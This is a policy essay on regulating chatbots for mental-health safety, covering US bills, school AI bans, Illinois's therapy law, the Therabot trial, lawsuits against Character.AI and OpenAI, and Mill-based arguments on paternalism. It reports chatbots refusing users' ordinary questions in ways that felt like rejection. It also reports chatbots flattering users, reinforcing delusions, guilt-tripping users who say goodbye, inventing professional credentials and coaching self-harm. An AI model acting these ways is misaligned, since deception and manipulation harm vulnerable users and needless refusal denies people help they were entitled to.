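The committee narrowed the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) from requiring age checks for every chatbot user to requiring them only for users of "AI companions". These are chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and also do at least one of the following: show lasting affection for the user, respond to the user's emotional disclosures, or keep up a persona while posing as a sentient being, fictional character or social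 entity. Operators would have to freeze existing companion accounts until the owners proved they were adults.

The committee also raised the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per offence for a company that knowingly or recklessly offers a chatbot that induces minors to kill or injure themselves. The original offence covered users of any age, but the new text would not cover a chatbot that encouraged a 19-year-old to attempt suicide.

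The digital-rights group EFF argues that the definition is still vague enough to include a customer-service chatbot that responds kindly to a frustrated customer. That seems unlikely, because a chatbot must also simulate a relationship or emotional interaction to qualify. ChatGPT is harder to classify, because it might count as a companion under the bill when a teenager confides in it every night but would not when a classmate uses it for chemistry. EFF warns more convincingly that small developers may exclude all young people because the fines are large and the boundary is unclear.

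Two other bills would leave chatbots available to minors. Legis1, a site that tracks legislation, says the CHATBOT Act would let parents decide whether their children may use chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude, and would let parents read the conversations. The KIDS Act would only require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026).

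| Bill | Main rule for chatbots | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | No companion chatbots for under-18s | Approved by the Senate Judiciary Committee; no reported vote by the full Senate |
| CHATBOT Act | Parents control access and can read conversations | Approved by the Senate Commerce Committee |
| KIDS Act | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI | Passed by the House, 267 to 117 |

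The CHATBOT Act would bring supervision into the home. A parent who read the conversations might notice a delusional spiral, but few parents would read a hundred exchanges every evening. Children who are in danger from a parent would be less safe. Senator Curtis's office lists further provisions, including a ban on materially helping a minor plan suicide.

None of these bills is law, and any that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, describes senators' hopes of attaching child-safety measures to the annual defence bill, but the measure she identifies concerns lawsuits over sexual exploitation, not chatbots.

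States have been more active. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and opposes blanket bans, preferring parental controls and targeted safeguards. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that companies seek definitions that would exempt some of their key products. A ban on one category of chatbot gives companies a strong reason to seek such definitions.

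### Bans in New York City and Los Angeles schools

On 2 September 2026 New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI use by students up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. It affects nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's public school pupils, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The city also banned companion chatbots in every grade, as Fortune's *Mamdani to New York City kids no AI until high school* (2026) reports.

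Los Angeles followed the same day with a one-year ban on generative AI on school devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students, according to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*.

Mayor Zohran Mamdani's reasons were mainly educational. In the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference* (2026), he argues that children need to struggle with hard problems themselves and build relationships with their teachers. Those may be good reasons for a ban, but they have little to do with the safety of a teenager who uses a chatbot alone at night during a crisis.

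The bans will probably do little to reduce unsupervised use. Students are in school for only about 13% of the hours in a year (six and a half hours a day for 180 days), and a teacher is present for much of that time. Los Angeles previously let students aged 13 and over use AI under school supervision after a lesson on digital citizenship, LAist reports. The district has therefore ended supervised use but left students free to use the same chatbots on their own phones at home.

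Klein (2026) explains in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that enforcement is difficult even within schools because so many digital tools now include AI. The Los Angeles restrictions are also provisional. K-12 Dive reports that a committee will recommend a longer-term policy by the end of the school year.

### Illinois's law on AI therapy

A 2025 Illinois law restricts the use of AI for therapy for users of any age. Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users’ Mental Health*, an opinion article by two researchers, describes the law, under which only licensed professionals may offer therapy. These professionals may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, but must review and approve any treatment plan or therapeutic recommendation it generates. Products marketed as AI therapists appear to be illegal, and some have stopped accepting users in Illinois.

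The law should prevent chatbots from claiming false professional credentials. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a psychiatry journal, cites an investigation that found chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's platforms inventing professional degrees and licence numbers. A person who believes such a claim may trust the chatbot's advice when they need a clinician.

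But people can also seek something like therapy from a general assistant. Someone in Chicago can tell ChatGPT about their panic attacks every night, and the law barely covers that conversation because OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant. The editorial points out that companies can also describe their products as coaching or life advice.

The law could even move some people to less suitable products. If a purpose-built therapy app leaves Illinois, its users may turn to a general-purpose chatbot designed with less input from clinicians. The Undark article proposes a better rule, which would impose basic duties on any chatbot in an emotionally sensitive conversation, whatever its label. Operators would then have to monitor for those conversations, and would sometimes misidentify them.

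### The Therabot trial

At least one trial of supervised deployment has had encouraging results. For *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to Therabot, a purpose-built therapy chatbot, and 104 to a waiting list. The Therabot group received prompts to use it for four weeks and could continue for another four.

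Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points after four weeks with Therabot, compared with 2.6 on the waiting list. Symptoms of anxiety and eating disorders also improved more with Therabot. Participants used it for about six hours on average and rated their bond with it much as patients rate their bond with a human therapist.

Staff read the conversations after Therabot had replied, so they could correct a bad reply but not stop the user from seeing it first. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. That is about one intervention for every four users.

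The trial is good evidence that a specialised chatbot backed by staff can help patients more than waiting for treatment. It doesn't show that Therabot works as well as a human therapist, or that it would be safe without the staff. Vinh, Goodman and Sherrill stress in *Psychiatry's Blind Spot* that the results came under controlled conditions, which people who confide in a general-purpose chatbot don't have. Illinois's law would apparently prohibit a commercial service run like the trial, in which patients received therapeutic replies before any professional had approved them.

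### Reviewers for a million users

Six hours over eight weeks is 45 minutes a week. Suppose that a reviewer reads a conversation in a third of the time it took to have, and spends 30 hours a week reading. Giving a million users the same attention would require:

- 1,000,000 × 0.75 = 750,000 hours of conversation a week
- 750,000 ÷ 3 = 250,000 hours of reading
- 250,000 ÷ 30 = about 8,300 reviewers

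If each reviewer cost $60,000 a year, the service would cost about $500 a year per user. A health service might well consider that good value for patients who would otherwise wait months for treatment. But covering 1.2 billion users with the same habits would take 10 million reviewers and cost $600 billion a year.

Reviewing only what software flags needs far fewer people. The monitor in the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, raised 11,335 alarms per million users. Checking them all at five minutes each would take about 945 hours a week, or 32 reviewers. The rest of the 8,300 reviewers would mainly look for what the software missed, including bad replies from the chatbot.

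Supervised-only access makes sense for a clinic's patients. Requiring it for everyone would effectively ban chatbots for most people, and it would not stop people from running a model unsupervised on their own computers.

### Testing and surveillance on the medical-device model

Medical-device regulation combines testing before release with monitoring afterwards. In the United States, software can count as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The FDA asks for more evidence when the risk is greater. Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have contributed to.

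The definition leaves much the same gap as Illinois's law. The FDA judges a product's intended use largely from what its maker claims, and generally does not enforce device rules against low-risk products that promote only general wellness. A company that sells a general assistant can therefore avoid those rules even if millions of people use it for emotional support. When the FDA's digital health advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, the agency had not authorised any such device.

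Speed is another obstacle, as Frances and Ramos complained. The FDA can approve a manufacturer's planned changes in advance, so the manufacturer does not have to apply again for each one. That would help with routine updates, but less with a new model whose behaviour nobody can predict.

Testing before release would catch common failures, such as a chatbot that regularly agrees with delusions, but would miss rare ones. Even if none of Therabot's 106 users had suffered serious harm, the 3/*n* rule would rule out only rates of serious harm above about 1 in 35. Monitoring after release could find rarer harms, but only after some users had suffered them and only if somebody connected them with the chatbot.

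Vinh and colleagues want standards for every chatbot that may function as therapeutic support, whether or not its maker intended that use. The American Medical Association has asked Congress to clarify when AI tools count as medical devices and to require reports of adverse events, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA urges lawmakers to implement stronger safeguards for AI chatbots*. Reporting duties should depend on known use as well as marketing, because an operator cannot reasonably treat conversations about suicide as unexpected once it estimates that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning.

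A Senate draft from September 2026 goes further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, so users could lose existing protections if the federal rules were weaker.

### The theory of defective design

Under liability law, a person who has suffered harm, or their family, can sue and try to show that the chatbot's design was defective. This does not require a regulator to approve the chatbot in advance. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Some instead ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

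Comparisons between chatbots are useful evidence under the first test. If one product encourages a simulated user's suicide plan and a competitor's responds safely to the same user, a plaintiff can argue that a safer design was feasible. If no safer design were possible, a plaintiff would have to argue that the company should not have sold the product at all, a much harder case to win.

The plaintiff must also prove that the defect contributed to the harm, which is often difficult after a suicide.

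### The Garcia ruling

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. She alleged that the app had drawn him into a harmful relationship with a character. According to the psychiatry editorial, her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, not about the ideas expressed in its conversations, so a plaintiff can more easily object to a missing age check than to a character's opinion. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

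The ruling removed an important early obstacle for the family, but it did not establish that the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided those questions. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors five months after the ruling. The lawsuits may have contributed to that decision, though the company was also under pressure from regulators and the public.

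### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own state courts. Stanciuc (2026) summarises their allegations in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*. The states claim that OpenAI won users' trust by designing ChatGPT to be agreeable and imitate compassion, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. They also claim that the company misled the public about safety.

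Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). No court has yet ruled on whether these allegations are true.

The states rely mainly on consumer-protection law, which usually lets them challenge a misleading or unfair practice without proving that it caused a particular death, one of the hardest problems in the families' cases. The states also allege a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health or safety. That theory is less certain, and Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected it in a 2021 opioid case.

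The states want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. They also want to restrict OpenAI's development of models that can improve themselves, which has little to do with how chatbots respond to lonely teenagers.

OpenAI replies that ChatGPT has protections for teenagers that many other AI products lack. The company told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. These figures describe typical use and don't rule out serious harm to a minority. If 1% of teenagers used ChatGPT for five hours a day, they would add only three minutes to the average. Teenagers who use it for homework may also use it for emotional support.

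OpenAI's argument for industry-wide rules is stronger, because a court order against OpenAI would not protect Replika users. Still, suits against one company can lead to changes without a final judgment. Levy reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to stronger child-safety measures as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, and then urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

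### Whom lawsuits miss

Liability can prevent harm if the prospect of paying damages persuades a company to add a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and would prevent ten deaths a year, each of which would lead to $10 million in damages. The company would avoid $100 million in damages, so adding the safeguard would save it money. But if only one death in five led to a successful claim, the company would expect to avoid only $20 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. Liability alone may therefore be too weak when harm is hard to trace.

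Many people would never bring a claim. Some have no relatives who know about the conversations, and others suffer harms, such as lost sleep or a neglected friendship, that are too small to justify a lawsuit. A small app maker may be unable to pay damages, and someone who runs a free model at home may have nobody to sue.

Contracts can also keep claims out of court by requiring private arbitration. In November 2026, Hawley and Senator Richard Durbin introduced a bill that would stop companies from using arbitration agreements signed before a dispute when a minor is harmed online. Mollenkamp's report concerns the gaming platform Roblox, but the same issue could arise with a chatbot's terms of service. The bill would not help adults who had accepted similar terms.

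## What restrictions cost users

Lawsuits miss many of the people chatbots harm, while bans and limits restrict even people who would never have come to harm. Many of these people are adults, and some would lose help or company they cannot easily replace.

### Mill's case for leaving adults alone

The classic argument for letting adults take their own risks comes from *On Liberty* (1859), in which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may compel a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. The adult's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for compulsion, though other people may reason with them, persuade them or beg them. Mill thought that adults usually know and care more about their own lives than any official does, and that the public tends to interfere in the wrong places. On this principle, someone who talks to a chatbot alone and threatens nobody should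 be free to continue without a stranger reading the conversation.

Mill also discussed the sale of dangerous substances. He accepted warning labels, since a buyer could hardly object to knowing the danger. But he objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase because it would make legitimate use "sometimes impossible, always expensive", and supervised-only access to chatbots has the same problem.

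Philosophers since Mill, notably Joel Feinberg, have distinguished soft paternalism, which is stepping in when a person's choice is uninformed or involuntary, from hard paternalism, which is overriding an informed and voluntary choice. Mill accepted the soft kind. He wrote that if someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the bystander should warn them and let them decide, unless they are a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think clearly.

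Mill's argument against compelling users is a much weaker argument against restricting companies. A rule against chatbots making users feel guilty for saying goodbye doesn't stop users from doing anything they want to do. A product can also undermine the choice its maker claims to respect. A user who trusts a chatbot because it has agreed with them fifty times, without knowing that it agrees with nearly everyone, is not making a fully informed choice.

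Soft paternalism is easy to abuse. If officials treat an unwise choice as proof that the person was unable to choose, anyone who disagrees with them about what is wise counts as incompetent. The evidence of impaired judgement has to come from something other than the choice itself, such as confusion or several nights without sleep.

### Crisis, delusion and loneliness

Many suicidal crises pass within hours or days, and people in them often have mixed feelings about dying. A brief intervention that delays action therefore fits soft paternalism well. But suicidal thoughts vary greatly, and someone who sometimes wishes they would not wake up may be quite able to decide whether to ring a crisis line.

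Repeating a recommendation is persuasion, which Mill allowed. A tenth reminder from the most persistent chatbots Nepal and colleagues tested may be irritating or useless, but the user can still ignore it. Alerting a relative against the user's wishes is harder to justify. Soft paternalism can justify it only if the danger is imminent and the user's judgement is impaired.

A person with a developing delusion who keeps using a chatbot is acting on a false belief, so their choice is poorly informed, although they would deny it. Yet a false belief alone does not make someone incompetent. If it did, the state could supervise anyone with a foolish investment plan. At an early stage, soft paternalism supports disagreeing with the user, explaining why chatbots tend to agree, and suggesting a break. If the chatbot's earlier replies encouraged the belief, correcting them is no more paternalistic than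 a newspaper's correction. If the person later becomes too ill to weigh evidence, doctors in many countries can treat them without consent, but only after an examination and under legal safeguards. A chatbot's operator has neither, so it should try to involve a clinician instead of deciding for itself.

Loneliness is different because it does not usually impair judgement. Stopping a lonely adult from talking to a chatbot for their own good is hard paternalism, which Mill's principle forbids. One can reject this restriction and still accept seat-belt laws, which critics of Mill can cite because most people accept them even though drivers know the risk. A seat belt takes two seconds to fasten and clearly saves lives. Losing their main source of conversation is a much greater burden for a lonely person, and the evidence that it would help them is weak.

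### OpenAI's promise to adults

Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, takes a position close to Mill's for adults and a much more protective one for teenagers. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, he acknowledges that the three principles in the title conflict. He wants conversations with AI to be legally protected like those between patients and doctors, with exceptions for dangers such as threats to someone's life. His company's motto on freedom is "Treat our adult users like adults". An adult who asks for flirtatious talk should get it, and one writing a story that depicts a suicide should get help with the story. For teenagers, he puts safety before privacy and freedom, so ChatGPT should refuse both requests.

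OpenAI has since moved slowly towards giving adults more freedom. In October 2025 Altman wrote that restrictions meant to protect people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many others, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again* (2026). He also announced that verified adults would be able to generate erotica (Nolan, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, 2025). In March 2026 the company postponed that feature to work on higher priorities, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026).

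Critics object to the order of these steps. In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, the youth-safety consultant Vaishnavi J (2025) calls teenagers' safety a condition for such companies to be in the market at all. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that OpenAI's own wellbeing council appeared to oppose adult mode.

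A deeper objection is that Altman's examples all concern things an adult has asked for. Respecting adults' requests is a good reason to help with the story about suicide, but it doesn't justify sycophancy, which most users didn't choose or notice and which can lead them into delusions.

OpenAI also overrides some adults' choice of model. It moves distressed users to another model, and according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), the head of ChatGPT confirmed in late September 2025 that it does the same in emotional conversations generally. This is reasonable if someone may be in danger, but a conversation about a dead parent is also emotional. Unless there are signs of danger, the company should let the user switch back.

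### People with no other help

Telling someone to see a professional is useful only if they can reach one. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite estimates that up to 85% of people with mental disorders receive no care, especially in low- and middle-income countries. The causes include staff shortages, cost, distance and stigma. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues report that nearly half the world's population lives in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 people. Sub-Saharan Africa has fewer than one per 500,000.

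If 5% of 100,000 people each needed one hour of care a month, they would need 5,000 hours in total. One psychiatrist who saw patients for 30 hours a week could provide about 130 hours a month, less than 3% of that. Nurses, counsellors and relatives also provide a lot of care, so the real gap is smaller, but no plausible amount of recruitment would close it soon.

People in rich countries can also lack alternatives. For *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), Tang, Qian and colleagues interviewed a disabled American woman who uses ChatGPT to save her limited energy for the people she can see. She told them that without it she would be "more alone and more sad" and would still not have a full social calendar.

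None of this shows that chatbots help, but a rule that takes them away from people in distress should include a plan for who will help those people instead.

### Refusals that feel like rejection

A chatbot can also remain available but refuse to discuss what matters to the user. Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. One user told a chatbot that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and it replied that it could not give medical advice. He felt the chatbot was no longer on his side and began to wonder what would happen to his information. Another said he felt he was losing a friend when the chatbot stopped talking to him.

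The survey results were more mixed. Participants rated the effects of refusals in written scenarios from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' 4.07, both close to neutral. Ratings were higher for long-term effects than for short-term ones. The man who felt he had lost a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help, though he lived ten minutes from a crisis centre. The sample was small. Most of the scenarios came from online complaints, so ordinary refusals may do less harm.

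The professionals generally still favoured referral to a human, because they considered a chatbot's replies in a crisis too unpredictable. One accepted that merely giving a crisis number could feel to users as if "the AI is hanging up on them". *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) calls this kind of injury "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and warns that distress from a refusal could increase the physical danger the refusal was meant to prevent. This proposed mechanism is plausible, but nobody knows how often it occurs.

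Much of this harm is avoidable. The chatbot could ask what the user meant before refusing, attribute a refusal to its own limits rather than to something the user did, and let the user keep talking after giving a helpline number. One participant suggested a mode in which people could keep writing without the chatbot giving advice. Operators could also explain the limits before anyone confides in the chatbot, so that a refusal would be less of a shock.

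### When a companion changes or disappears

The best-documented loss to users followed an attempt to protect children. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the developer of the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The developer strengthened age checks and removed erotic roleplay for all users worldwide. Companions that had been affectionate the day before now responded to advances with "let's change the subject".

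De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from the weeks around the update. Before it, users wrote roughly 23 or 24 positive posts a day and as many negative ones. Afterwards, they wrote 60 positive posts a day and 141 negative ones. Moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Seven weeks after the update, the company let users who had joined before February restore the old version.

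The researchers also asked 120 Replika users how much they would mourn various losses, on a scale from 0 to 100. Losing their Replika averaged 64, compared with 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. The team recruited these devoted users through Replika's own channels, so the result does not describe ordinary chatbot users. Participants were also predicting their grief, not reporting it. Still, for some people the loss is much more than an inconvenience.

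OpenAI's GPT-4o produced a similar reaction on a general-purpose chatbot. The company removed it in August 2025, restored it for paying subscribers within days, and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 after about two weeks' notice (OpenAI, 2026). By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That share of the 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time would be 900,000 people. The 0.1% figure understates the model's appeal, because only subscribers could choose it.

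Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Many people objected to having no say, and one compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who takes away the plate and insists on knowing what the child wants. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so the study can't establish how many users shared the protesters' feelings. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the Replika change provoked stronger signs of loss than the switch to GPT-5.

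Someone who grieves for a chatbot that reinforced their delusions has suffered a real loss but may still be better off without it, so grief is not always a reason to keep a chatbot available. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers the attachment itself a safety concern, because a model that is good at pleasing people can lead them to campaign against its retirement. GPT-4o was also the model used in most of the harmful conversations in the Stanford-led study.

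*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison, covers 30 cases in which a company altered or ended a companion chatbot, 15 of them for safety or regulatory reasons. For 19 of the cases, the researchers used software to detect signs of distress in 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it, and allowed for trends in unrelated forums. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1% when the change came. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5%, but that estimate is uncertain, with a range from a 1% fall to a 25% rise.

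These changes are modest. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%. The software measured language rather than illness, and it might misread posts about a companion's "death". The researchers also mostly included changes that had already provoked complaints, which probably makes the average look worse. Even so, a company that restricts a companion to prevent suicides should check that the restriction does not contribute to them.

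How the company makes the change seems to matter. Posts expressing loneliness increased more when it offered no practical help, such as a way to export old conversations or temporary access to the previous version, and it offered none in 22 of the 30 cases. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) explains that grief for a companion can be hard to resolve because the app may still be there, but with what seems like a different companion in it. A clear ending, with notice and time to say goodbye, would probably be kinder. This costs a company very little, so regulators should require it whenever the danger is not urgent.

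### Whether users move to riskier products

Opponents of restrictions often warn that users will switch to less guarded chatbots or download a model that nobody monitors, and some users do try. One of Tang and colleagues' participants turned to Gemini after ChatGPT refused her. Do and colleagues cite research showing that many users of the companion app Soulmate tried to recreate their companions elsewhere when the app closed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users built their own versions of the model before its retirement.

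These accounts show that some people switch chatbots, but not how many do or whether they switch to a worse one. Gemini is not obviously less guarded than ChatGPT, and the Gemini model in Nepal and colleagues' test was among the most persistent in recommending help. The accounts also concern people with strong attachments, who have more reason than most to switch.

How much displacement would defeat a restriction depends on the risks. Suppose a restriction cuts the risk of serious harm on a product from *r* to *s*, and a share *d* of users move to an alternative with a higher risk, *R*. The restriction still reduces harm overall as long as:

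*d* < (*r* − *s*)/(*R* − *s*)

If a restriction lowers a chatbot's risk from 10 to 5 per million users, and those who leave switch to an alternative with a risk of 30 per million, the restriction does more good than harm unless more than 20% of users leave. These numbers are invented, but regulators could estimate the real ones by asking a sample of users what they used before and after a rule took effect. Displacement is a good reason to apply rules to a whole industry and to avoid needlessly annoying ones, though on present evidence it doesn't justify having no rules.

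### Rules based on a diagnosis

Frances and Ramos propose that chatbots be "contraindicated" for suicidal patients, which raises the possibility of excluding people by their medical condition instead of restricting everyone. A diagnosis does not reliably predict who will come to harm, so this approach is less precise than it sounds.

Suppose that 10,000 of a million users have a diagnosis of psychosis, and that 2% of them would be seriously harmed, compared with 0.05% of everyone else. A rule that barred the 10,000 would protect 200 people. It would also exclude 9,800 who would not have been seriously harmed, and it would not protect 495 of the 695 people harmed, because most users have no diagnosis. The percentages are invented, but any rare condition that causes only a minority of the harm would give a similar result.

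Restricting chatbot use by diagnosis would require people to reveal their medical history to a technology company, and might discourage some from seeing a doctor. It could also prevent someone with well-controlled schizophrenia from getting help with a job application. American disability law generally requires businesses that serve the public to base safety rules on actual risks, not stereotypes, although courts disagree about how far it applies to purely online services. It would be fairer to respond to what happens in the conversation and let people with a diagnosis choose extra protections.

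### Free speech

In the United States, restricting what a chatbot can tell an adult could also violate the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive information as well as the right to speak. In the Garcia case, the judge declined at an early stage to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech, but allowed the company to rely on its users' First Amendment rights. The case was settled, so no appeals court decided either point.

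The Supreme Court considered a closely related question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It reasoned that a social media company's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression, but it did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether the same protection would apply if a company left such choices to AI.

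If courts treat chatbot output as speech, rules aimed at its content will usually need a compelling reason and a narrow design. Courts would probably uphold a requirement that chatbots disclose they are machines, because they give states more freedom to require plain factual statements from businesses. A ban on emotional appeals would be harder to defend, at least if it covered adults.

Even a ban on encouraging suicide might be vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. In 2014 Minnesota's supreme court considered the case of a man who had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged strangers to kill themselves. The court struck down the parts of a state law that banned encouraging or advising suicide, but upheld the ban on assisting it. A chatbot company could cite that ruling, and the state could answer that it is regulating a defective product rather than a person's opinions, which is roughly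 how the judge in Garcia treated the app's design.

New York's law raises a different problem, because adults who decline an age check get the children's version. In 1957 the Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law against selling anyone books unsuitable for minors, because it left adults with only what was fit for children. New York can reply that adults need only prove their age. The Court accepted that burden in *Paxton* for sexual material, but not for conversation in general.

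### A proportionality test

Courts in Canada and much of Europe judge limits on people's rights by asking whether they are proportionate. A version for chatbots needs four questions:

1. Does the measure reduce a serious harm?
2. Would a milder measure do?
3. Who bears the cost?
4. Can the user contest it?

A hypothetical 58-year-old man lives alone after a divorce. He goes to work, sleeps reasonably well and talks to a chatbot from eight until midnight every night, mostly about football, his marriage and the news. A legislator proposes limiting every adult to two hours of chatbot use a day, the same as California's default for children.

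Loneliness is a serious harm, but nobody has shown that the cap would reduce it. The 28-day trial by MIT and OpenAI did not randomise how long people used ChatGPT, and nobody in it used ChatGPT for anywhere near four hours a day, as this man does. Do and colleagues cite a study in which people with few friends were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, and such use was associated with lower wellbeing. The loneliness could easily have come first. The cap would free 14 hours of his week, which he might spend with his sister or watching television.

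A compulsory cap is unnecessary until milder measures have failed. An operator could let heavy adult users set their own limits, train the chatbot to flatter them less, and stop it from making them feel guilty when they say goodbye. The chatbot could occasionally ask whether they have seen anyone lately, and help them find a local club if they want one. The operator could test these measures by offering them to a random half of its heavy adult users and measuring loneliness in both halves three months later.

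The restrictions would burden the user most, since he would lose about 730 hours of conversation a year. The operator might even save money, because the user pays the same subscription however long he talks. The restrictions would also burden adults who use the chatbot at work, although nobody was worried about them.

A cap fixed by law would also leave him no way to object. A default limit would be better if he could switch it off himself after reading a short explanation. An appeal that required him to prove to the company that he is mentally healthy would be worse than the cap, because he would have to give up his privacy to talk to the chatbot in the evenings again.

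The cap therefore fails on all four questions. The rules against flattery and manipulative farewells pass because he loses almost nothing under them and can still talk until midnight.

The answer would change if he started to write that his neighbours were sending him messages through the radio, and mentioned that he had been sleeping three hours a night and had stopped going to work. The possible harm would then be serious, and there would be evidence of impaired judgement besides the hours he spends chatting. The chatbot should disagree with him gently, suggest a doctor and encourage him to ring his sister. If he refuses and had already named her as a contact for such situations, a human reviewer could decide to alert her, which would respect a choice he made when he was well. The alert should disclose only that there is reason for concern, and he should be able to read and dispute it.

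If he had named nobody and there was no sign of immediate danger, the operator should keep offering help but do nothing more. He might then get worse without anyone coming to help, and supporters of Mill should admit that leaving adults free carries this risk. But if he wrote that he intended to die that night, a short intervention against his wishes would pass the test, provided it brought someone trained to help him and he could challenge it afterwards.
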